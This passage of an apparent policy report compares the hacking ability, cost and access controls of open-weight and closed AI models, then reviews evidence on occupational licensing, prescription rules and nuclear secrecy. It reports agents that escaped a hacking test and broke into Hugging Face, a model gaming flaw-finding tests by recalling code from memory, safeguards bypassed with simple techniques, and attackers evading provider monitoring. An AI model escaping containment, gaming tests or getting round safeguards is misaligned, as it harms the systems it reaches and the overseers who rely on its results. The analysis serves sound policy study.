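GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. The larger gap matters to anyone who wants a model to hack without supervision, though AISI has fewer long tests and treats their results as weaker evidence. GLM-5.2 was also further behind in general ability than in hacking. It scored well below Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI wrote itself so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

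The open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low price matters less if the attempt fails halfway, and V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out seven months earlier. But AISI found a large price gap even on tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time. Each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, about a 45th as much.

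AISI warned that these results didn't show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

Kimi K3, the next open-weight model, didn't match them. Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American officials tested it between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. These results are less alarming than they sound because the simulated network has no defenders watching it and there is no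 penalty for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3 was weaker still at building exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. The officials used ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the browser to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% by reaching the earlier stages, but it never got as far as freely running its own code, which the best closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

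### GLM-5.3 and the end of Mythos Preview's lead

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was far behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these scores when Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters.

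Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, against Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder, private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware.

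Anthropic and Z.ai used different comparisons, which can make Anthropic's results look inconsistent with Z.ai's less flattering ones. GLM-5.3 was close to Anthropic's April model and well behind its June model. That fits CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed the best American models by about four months in hacking (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). By keeping Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic therefore seems to have gained four or five months before anyone could download a similar model.

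Other evidence suggests a longer lag. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to show similar progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) notes that closed models do this too. Remembering the original program helps a model spot a planted flaw, but not one that was already in the original. Tests that use well-known open-source code may therefore overstate how well any model would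 do against unfamiliar software.

The lag also depends on who is using the models. In the government tests of hacking ability, the closed models ran with their external safeguards switched off, and most attackers can't get that version. For them, GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of that strength they could use freely, even though comparable closed models had existed for four months.

Z.ai's two-week delay probably did little about this. Its security partners may have fixed some flaws in that time, but Anthropic still got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques. Several developers also released altered versions within days.

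### Learning from a closed model's answers

Rival developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. The answers can teach their model how to break a problem into steps or when to use a tool, often at a much lower cost than developing these skills independently. Any model that answers outsiders' requests is somewhat exposed to distillation, however well its developer guards the weights.

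Providers can limit the damage by watching for suspicious patterns of requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Restricting a model to vetted users also helps, because fewer people can collect its answers. But an approved customer could still pass answers on, and a developer that spreads its requests over many accounts may look like many ordinary users.

Distillation copies some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker than American models at building exploits. If Moonshot relied on a closed model's answers, safeguards that block attack code would also have kept it out of those answers. Moonshot could then have copied general programming skill but had few examples of a finished attack. This is only a possible explanation, because a model can lag in one skill for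 many other reasons.

GLM-5.3 shows how a developer might catch up with a stronger model without training on its outputs. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai kept the design of GLM-5.2 and only fine-tuned the model further. The model practised programming and security tasks in simulated workspaces, where a separate AI system checked its work and it earned rewards for success. Z.ai used AI agents to build many of these workspaces.

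Z.ai's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Z.ai had wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and hadn't aimed for such a large improvement in exploiting them. The improvement weakens the case for any plan that relies on stopping distillation, because a model that learns by practice needs fewer of another model's answers. But Z.ai didn't disclose its training data, so distillation could also have contributed.

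### The shutdown of June 2026

Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even one of its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

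Export controls normally cover the transfer of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model, and reported doubts that the government has that power. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so both models went offline for everyone.

Access came back in stages. By the end of June the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. It withdrew the order entirely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

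Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the shutdown, but accounts differ on the date. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts the release one day after the American order, while CAISI dates it to 16 June. They are probably describing different events. Digital Applied (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from 13 June, but that the company didn't publish the weights until 16 June. The later date is the relevant one for comparing open and restricted access, because until then Z.ai could still have withheld the weights.

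For two weeks, people outside the United States couldn't use Anthropic's best public model but could download a strong Chinese one. This is weaker evidence that the order was futile than it seems. Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order, because training a model takes far longer than four days. GLM-5.2 was also less capable than the models the government was worried about. CAISI measured it at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

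Customers who lost Fable 5 also had better closed substitutes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover, scored 38.1% and 40.7% on the same test. The main advantage of GLM-5.2 for these customers was that no government could switch it off. It was also cheap, and it came second to Fable 5 in one public ranking of website-building ability based on people's preferences.

Nobody can tell from this episode whether the order prevented any harm, because that would require knowing what foreign spies would have done with Fable 5 in those weeks and whether they used something else instead. The order is also a poor test of selective restrictions, since in practice everyone lost access to the model. A provider that already knew who its users were could have blocked some of them and kept serving the rest.

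### Did defenders use the extra time?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April mainly because the model could build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it could turn flaws into small building blocks for an attack and then combine them into a complete attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, which gave chosen defenders the model first, as an initiative worth more than $100 million.

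The participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. This is the best evidence that defenders did something useful with their head start. But it is only a count of flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

That last step can be slow, and AI is making the wait more dangerous. When a company announces a fix, it also tells attackers that there was a flaw to exploit. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. An attacker who can do this can cheaply target anyone who hasn't installed the update.

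Many unknown flaws also remained. In September, after Glasswing had been running for about five months, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for new ones. Over one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. Finding them should have taken much longer if defenders had already fixed every flaw a model this capable could find.

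It's hard to say whether wider access would have done better. Axios reported that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel at the core of many servers. That is fewer than Glasswing found, but the companies behind the two totals may count flaws differently. Z.ai also announced its total before it published GLM-5.3's weights, so the total doesn't measure what the public can do with that model.

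Defenders' head start may have been less exclusive than it appeared. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, a public model, was as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. CAISI's figures only partly support this. GPT-5.5 solved more security puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%), but Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. To the extent that the two models were equally capable, defenders' advantage over attackers came as much from the safeguards on GPT-5.5 as from the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

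### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of restrictions hindering a defender. Limits on public access couldn't have prevented the attack, because it came from a developer's own agents, which had escaped from a hacking test.

When closed models blocked its investigation, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, according to Axios. Z.ai had published the weights only about a month before.

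Hugging Face isn't a typical victim, though. Its staff work with open-weight models every day. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and a hospital or a small city government probably couldn't set up a model that large on its own hardware during an emergency. It could rent one from a hosting company, but might be reluctant to send details of the break-in to a company it had never dealt with.

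An arrangement like Glasswing could also have solved the problem if Hugging Face had been approved for unrestricted security work beforehand. But organisations don't know when they will be attacked, and many won't apply for special access until they need it. To prevent a repeat of Hugging Face's experience, providers have to approve defenders in advance or be able to approve them within hours.

### Does monitoring deter attackers?

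Closed models may prevent some misuse by making people afraid to attempt it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers had good reason to avoid the best models until June 2026 because, even if they got past the safeguards, the provider kept a record of what they typed. Anyone who later examined it could learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe considers GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model good enough at long tasks to free attackers from this risk.

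The argument is plausible, but deterrence is difficult to measure because people who are deterred don't appear in anyone's records. Anthropic's threat reports describe spies and criminals who used Claude for whole campaigns despite the logging, so logging didn't deter everyone. Some may have trusted their fake accounts to hide them. A group working for a foreign government also has less to fear from exposure than a criminal who might be arrested, although it still loses methods it would like to use again.

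If Saxe is right, careful attackers should have started moving to open-weight models after June. But a closed provider cannot tell whether an attacker has moved or given up, so a drop in detected misuse could be either a good sign or a very bad one.

Attackers also have to pay more to run a model privately. Tom's Hardware estimates that renting eight high-end Nvidia chips to run GLM-5.3 would cost about $30 an hour, and that generating 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. Z.ai's own service charges $4.40 per million output tokens, or $440 for the same amount, so running the model privately appears to cost about 19 times as much.

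The real difference is probably smaller. Tom's Hardware assumes the chips generate only 100 tokens a second, as they might for a single user. The same chips can serve many requests at once, so an attacker running dozens of agents would pay much less per token. Attackers also don't have to remove the refusals themselves, since other people have already published altered versions. These costs might stop a teenager but not a successful ransomware group, and Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models the way they already sell stolen passwords.

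Renting chips or using a hosting company also leaves records, even if nobody reads the conversations. A reader who replied to Saxe suggested that these records and the difficulty of running large models were two reasons attackers hadn't made more use of earlier DeepSeek models.

Saxe thinks it is too late to keep capable hacking agents from attackers, and that the priority should be to get the best models to defenders and the companies that build their security products. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban open-weight models. He would accept that some attackers will reach the closed models too, since they would at least be under observation there.

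This is a good argument against denying ordinary users access to closed models, because a provider can't monitor people it has turned away. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because the provider can't monitor people who run the model themselves either. Monitoring works best when the closed model is much better than anything an attacker can run privately, and each improvement in open-weight models makes it easier for attackers to do without the closed one.

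### When better tools help attackers and when they help defenders

Saxe is betting that defenders will gain more than attackers if both get better tools. Whether they do may depend on how good the tools are. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit first and defenders later. In a ground war between two small armies, invaders can slip through gaps along the border, but if both armies become very large, the defenders can cover all of it.

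The search for software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them. Defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws they found and the defenders missed, an average of 100 × p × (1 − p).

With poor tools, each side finds 10 out of 100 flaws. Defenders will on average have fixed one of the ten that attackers find, so nine remain usable. With better tools that find half the flaws, attackers can use 25. With excellent tools that find 90%, the number falls back to nine, because defenders have fixed most of the flaws.

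The last column of the table drops the assumption that everyone installs the fixes. If each fix reaches only half of all computers, attackers can still use the flaw on the other half.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on an average computer if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws if fixes reach half of computers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
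| 70% | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

When updates are slow, better tools never start to favour defenders. In this example, the number of usable flaws eventually falls only if fixes reach more than half of all computers. Wide access to the same AI model could therefore make a browser that updates itself overnight more secure and factory equipment that nobody has updated in years less secure.

The example also shows what a temporary restriction can achieve. If defenders have a model that finds half the flaws while attackers still find 10%, and everyone installs the fixes, attackers can use only five flaws. Once attackers get an equally good model, the number could rise to 25. It would probably rise less in practice, because similar models tend to find the same flaws and the defenders will have fixed many of those. If the defenders by then have a model that finds 90%, the number stays at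 five.

A four-month lag is therefore most useful to organisations that can find and fix flaws and update their systems within four months, and that get each new model before attackers get the previous one. Nobody knows what share of flaws today's models find, so we can't tell which row of the table applies. Security also depends on more than finding flaws. The attackers in Taiwan got in largely through passwords based on employee numbers, which would have worked even if every program on the network had been free of flaws.

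## Did limiting expert work to licensed people make it better and safer?

The AI restrictions of 2026 have lasted months at most, but for well over a century governments have restricted which people may do expert work. An occupational licence is legal permission to do a job. In the United States, licensing laws cover nearly 30% of workers and at least 1,100 occupations, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*.

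Most research on licensing concerns honest mistakes, such as a midwife spreading an infection because nobody taught her to wash her hands. Much less of it is about people who intend harm, though studies of prescription drugs cover some deliberate misuse.

### The case for and against licences

The usual argument for licensing starts with customers who can't judge what they are buying. Suppose half of a town's electricians do good work, which is worth $100 to a customer and costs the electrician $80 to do. The other half do poor work, which is worth $40 and costs $30. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. That doesn't cover the good electricians' costs, so they leave, and only poor work remains.

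In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can fix a market like this. If the law keeps out the bad electricians, customers will pay up to $100 and the good ones can make a living again. Leland also warned that if a profession chooses its own standard, it may set it too high.

Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets made the best-known case against licensing in 1945. They argued that strict licensing reduces the number of practitioners, which raises prices. NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997) reports later economists' reply that customers who trust the quality may buy more of the service. Theory alone therefore can't show whether customers gain.

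People who can't pay the higher price may hire someone cheaper, do the job themselves or go without. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) lists other ways licensing could backfire. For example, practitioners with little competition may spend less time with each customer, or settle where they want to live, leaving rural areas short of doctors.

Licensing can improve the work of the professionals who remain and still make the public less safe, if enough customers start doing the job themselves. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a job is done safely 80% of the time without licensing, 90% of the time by a licensed professional and 50% of the time when people do it themselves. If a share s of customers switch to doing it themselves, the overall rate is 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s, or 0.9 − 0.4s. That is above 80% only if fewer than a quarter of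 customers switch. If amateurs did the job safely 75% of the time, licensing would improve overall safety as long as fewer than two-thirds switched.

Overall, the research is inconclusive. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 studies. Three found that licensing improved results for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral. Both organisations tend to favour lighter regulation, but a larger problem is that the count combines very different jobs and rules, so individual cases are more informative.

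### Early laws on midwives

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. Most American women then gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, about 650 women died for every 100,000 births. The leading cause in the early decades was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants often carried from one patient to the next.

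During those 40 years, 22 states introduced licences for midwives at different times, so Anderson and colleagues could compare changes in death rates between states with and without a new law. They found that licensing reduced deaths by 7 to 8%, or about 44 for every 100,000 births. Before the First World War, midwives attended only about 40% of births. If all the improvement was among their patients, deaths in that group fell by about 18%.

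General progress in hygiene could have produced a similar fall, so the researchers also looked at deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should have reduced too. Licensing laws had no visible effect on either. Maternal deaths also had not begun to fall in the licensing states before the laws took effect.

Many of the laws required very little of midwives. Mississippi required no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these lenient laws cut deaths by about 5%. States that required an exam did no better. Those that required a diploma from a midwifery school may have, but the estimate is too imprecise to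 be sure.

Several states' laws also banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and those in New Jersey and Washington required midwives to call a doctor if labour was abnormal.

Licensing doesn't seem to have left many women without help. Census records suggest that the number of professional midwives rose slightly after a licensing law passed, though the increase could be chance. Nobody knows how many untrained neighbours and relatives stopped attending births, because the census mostly missed them. But they typically attended one or two births a year, while licensed midwives in some northern cities attended nearly 50, so a few extra professionals could have replaced many amateurs. Some laws also allowed informal help. Missouri exempted women who didn't charge, and Utah let unlicensed people attend births in emergencies or where there was no licensed practitioner.

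Licensing helped most where women relied most on midwives. It reduced maternal deaths by about 9% in states with relatively large black populations but had almost no effect in other states. Deaths of nonwhite infants also fell by nearly 10%, though Anderson and colleagues are less certain of their results for infants because many other campaigns to save babies were under way.

Many doctors had wanted to abolish midwifery, which might well have cost lives. Studies at the time found that mothers were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Doctors overused forceps and attended births after seeing patients with infectious diseases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because families probably called them to the most difficult births. But most states already licensed doctors by 1900, and licensing had not stopped them from spreading infection.

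### Stricter rules for dentists and tradespeople

Every American state already required dentists to have a licence when researchers compared their rules, so the studies of dentistry examine the effects of making a licence harder to get. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) examined the teeth of young Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. They classed a state as strict if fewer than 80% of candidates passed its licensing exam and it was reluctant to accept dentists from elsewhere. In lenient states, more than 90% passed and outside dentists could move in more easily.

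Recruits from states with strict dental licensing rules had no better teeth than recruits from other states. In 1981, Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston studied naval recruits and also found little sign that licensing rules affected dental health. But a state that went from lenient to strict rules could expect dental prices to rise by 14 to 16%, NBER reported, and dentists in strict states earned 10% more.

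The same two economists produced the standard example used to argue that licensing can kill people. Comparing American states, they found more accidental electrocutions where there were fewer electricians per person, and stricter licensing tended to go with fewer electricians. They argued that people who can't find or afford an electrician do their own wiring. That is plausible, but states with few electricians may also have older houses or more farm machinery, which could also explain the deaths. This is much weaker evidence than the midwifery study, which followed the same states before and after they changed the law.

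Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where people hire professionals for home improvements. Their data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the construction trade magazine JLC. Licences appeared on professionals' profiles at different times, so the researchers could check whether customers' choices changed when a licence appeared. Customers cared far more about reviews and prices than about licences. In places with stricter licensing, the researchers found less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

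Ratings are a good measure of the quality customers can see, such as whether a painter turned up and did a neat job, but a poor measure of hidden dangers, which are the main reason to license electricians. A homeowner might give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire three years later.

Stricter rules sometimes improve the service for those who get it. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Hotz and Xiao, who found that American states with tougher child care rules had fewer but better centres. This is almost the same trade-off as in the invented example above. Whether children were better off overall depends on who looked after those who would otherwise have gone to a centre.

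### Nurses who do doctors' work

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and treat patients. They train for about half as long as doctors and earn about half as much. American states have different rules on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor's supervision.

In 2016, Morris Kleiner, who also worked on the dental study, and his colleagues examined laws that stop nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs. Anderson and colleagues report that these laws made routine check-ups for children more expensive and had no measurable effect on infant deaths. Infant deaths are a very blunt measure of check-up quality, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Markowitz and colleagues (2017) used more sensitive measures to study a related rule, which requires nurse-midwives to work under a doctor. The rule didn't affect babies' birth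 weight or the number of birth injuries, but it led to more caesareans.

Those studies compare laws, whereas *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares what happens to patients who see a nurse practitioner with what happens to those who see a doctor. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, began to let nurse practitioners work unsupervised. The study covers 1.1 million visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments over the next three years.

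Departments gave nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so a simple comparison would favour the nurses. Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff rota, which departments set months in advance. Patients who arrived on days with more nurse practitioners on duty were more likely to see one, but were no healthier or sicker than patients who came on other days.

| Outcome | Effect of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor |
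|---|---|
| Time in the department | 11% longer (about 18 minutes) |
| Cost of emergency care | 7% higher (about $66) |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 20% more likely (an increase of 0.25 percentage points) |
| Death within 30 days | No clear difference |

The result for deaths does not rule out harm. About 1.2% of patients died, and the plausible range runs from a decrease of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.11. An increase of 0.11 points would mean roughly one extra death for every 11 that would have happened anyway.

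Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and asked specialists for advice more often than doctors did, which helps explain the extra time and cost. Their care cost 7% more than doctors' care for patients with relatively few other illnesses and 25% more for patients with the most dangerous conditions. The gaps in time and cost were smaller among more experienced staff, but the gap in preventable hospital stays was not.

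Individual ability mattered more than job title. In a random pairing of a nurse practitioner and a doctor, the nurse practitioner would be more productive up to 38% of the time. Within each profession, replacing a practitioner who was better than three-quarters of colleagues with one who was better than only a quarter added about $900,000 a year to medical spending, about three times the average difference between the professions. Yet departments set pay and assigned difficult cases largely by profession, with little regard for individual performance.

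Every patient in this study received care, so the study can't show what happens when the alternative to a nurse is a long wait or no care. Chan made this point in an interview with the American Medical Association, which campaigns against wider powers for nurses. Smith reports in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* that Chan wants researchers to study waiting times, access and less urgent care next.

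Chan and Chen cite earlier work on state laws. One study found that people used more health care after states gave nurse practitioners wider powers, with some evidence of better quality. Another found better access to mental health care and better results. A third found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners changed very little. These results are compatible with the emergency department study, because a patient can be slightly worse off with a nurse practitioner than with a doctor but much better off than with neither.

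### Medicines with and without a prescription

Prescription rules restrict patients as well as experts, because an adult who wants a drug must first persuade a licensed professional to prescribe it. Someone who can't see a doctor may go without the drug, or rely on a website or chatbot to choose something else.

American federal rules on prescriptions date from 1938. The year before, 105 people died after taking elixir sulfanilamide, a liquid antibiotic, according to the Cato Institute, which opposes mandatory prescriptions. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. A prescription rule would have done little to protect patients, because doctors were prescribing the elixir without knowing about the poison. Testing the product before sale would have worked much better.

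*The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (Peltzman, 1987) looked for benefits by comparing countries that enforce prescription rules with countries that don't. In an article on the Cato Institute's website, Peltzman concluded that enforcement does not "systematically and substantially" reduce the abuse and misuse of drugs. He called his evidence "crude and tentative", which seems fair because he could compare little except death rates, and countries also differ in income and medical care.

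A more informative study, by Anca Cotet, is about laws that require doctors to examine patients physically before prescribing anything. These laws are meant to make it harder to get drugs illegally, but they also rule out many remote consultations. The Incidental Economist's *Deadly physical examination requirements* quotes the study's results. Deaths from injury fell by 6.7%, or 2.5 per 100,000 people, while deaths from disease rose by 1%, or 8.5 per 100,000. Overall, the laws were associated with six more deaths per 100,000 people. Both effects were larger in rural areas and where doctors were scarce.

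Official statistics count drug overdoses as injuries, so the laws may well have prevented some deaths from misuse. But they also seem to have harmed honest patients by making treatment harder to get. The study compared similar places with and without the laws, and some unmeasured difference between those places could explain a change as small as 1% in deaths from disease. The study is still valuable because it estimates both the misuse that a rule prevents and the harm to people who go without treatment.

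In March 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed a rule of this kind by approving a naloxone nasal spray for sale without a prescription. Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose and does almost nothing to someone who hasn't taken opioids. The person who gives it is often a friend or a passer-by. The case for open access seems unusually strong here, because a mistaken dose is rarely dangerous, while someone who overdoses and gets no naloxone may die before an ambulance arrives.

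The change was smaller than it sounds, because states had already let people get naloxone from a pharmacist without seeing a doctor. The spray also went on sale for about $45, which many people who use drugs would struggle to pay. The effect of the change on deaths is hard to isolate because the supply of illegal opioids and the availability of treatment were changing at the same time.

### When does a licence help?

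Most of these results fit a fairly simple explanation. Licensing helps if it removes dangerous practitioners and people can still get the service, but it does harm if those who lose the service end up with nothing or something worse. The early midwifery laws met both conditions for helping. The physical examination laws did the most harm where doctors were scarce.

The dental results are harder to explain. If higher prices kept people away from the dentist, recruits from strict states should have had worse teeth, unless better dentists made up for the missed visits. The stricter rules may also have done nothing for quality, and a 15% price rise may have kept few people away. Kleiner and Kudrle's comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities. It may also have missed the people with the least access to care, because the military doesn't accept everyone.

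Another explanation is that the first requirement produces most of the benefit and each later one adds less. Anderson and colleagues suggest something similar when they warn that tightening an existing licence may have quite different effects from introducing one. This would explain the results for dentists and supervised nurse-midwives even if no one went without care. It also fits the large benefit from midwifery laws that required only basic instruction.

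But extra training can still matter a lot in difficult work. Nurse practitioners were already highly qualified, but doctors still did better in the emergency department, especially with the sickest patients. So how much training to require probably depends on the task. Letting only doctors treat emergency patients would waste the skills of many nurses who could handle the simple cases, but ignoring training would put the most seriously ill patients at risk.

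A licence can also increase access. Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, found that home births rose by 20 to 30% when American states began to license midwives who weren't nurses, which gave these midwives a recognised way to work. Most of the women could presumably have gone to a hospital instead, so having more choice didn't necessarily make them safer.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of the midwifery laws outside towns to lax enforcement, for which there is good historical evidence. But rural women also had fewer trained midwives to turn to, which could explain the weaker effect too. Strict enforcement might therefore have left some of them to give birth alone.

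Licensing is least useful against poor work by people who already have a licence. An exam at the start of a career can't detect that a doctor later becomes careless, or that the whole profession shares a dangerous habit. Chan and Chen found large differences between colleagues with the same qualifications, which suggests that hospitals could gain more from tracking each practitioner's results than from changing the entry requirements.

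## Did secrecy and export controls keep dangerous knowledge from spreading?

On a few subjects, governments have tried to keep knowledge from people who might misuse it. This goes further than licensing laws, which restrict who may treat patients or wire a house but let anyone read the textbooks. The United States has tried to keep knowledge of nuclear weapons from spreading since the 1940s. It restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000, and in 2011 its advisers tried to keep parts of two bird flu studies from being published.

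Some of the knowledge got out in all three fields. The damage depended on how many people wanted to use it and what else they needed to do so.

### Secret designs and scarce material

American controls began with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which covered both material and information. The government took ownership of all fissile material in the country, the plutonium and enriched uranium that a bomb needs, and nobody else could own a plant that could produce it in quantity. A new Atomic Energy Commission could distribute small amounts for research and medicine, but never enough for a bomb, and it had to take material back from anyone who broke its safety rules. Under the Act and its 1954 successor, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone works it out.

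These controls have lasted, with changes, for 80 years, but the worst leak came before they began. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, the mental and manual skills that people can't write down. The spy Klaus Fuchs could pass on a description of the bomb but not the skills needed to make one. Even the Americans had underestimated this work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory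 because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

Dennis gives another example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

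These stories have other explanations too. Livermore was trying unfamiliar designs, and the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. The four-year delay may have been due as much to a shortage of material as to a lack of skill. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it.

Secrecy also hurt Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the American bomb. The 1946 Act cut Britain off from its American sources, so it had to work out much of the process again.

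### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore tested whether a small country could design a bomb without secret information. It asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from public sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

Two physicists started the work, and a third joined when it overran. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that no one could accidentally hint, for example by raising an eyebrow, that they were on the right track.

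Livermore had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three, with the team working part-time. Nobody built the weapon, but a veteran designer, James Frank, told the team that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

The laboratory's report drew a lot of attention when the government declassified it. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, summarises its message as essentially that no secrets were left in bomb design. That may be too strong. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were among the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The team also had to produce only a design, so it avoided most of the practical work that had given Livermore's own staff so much trouble.

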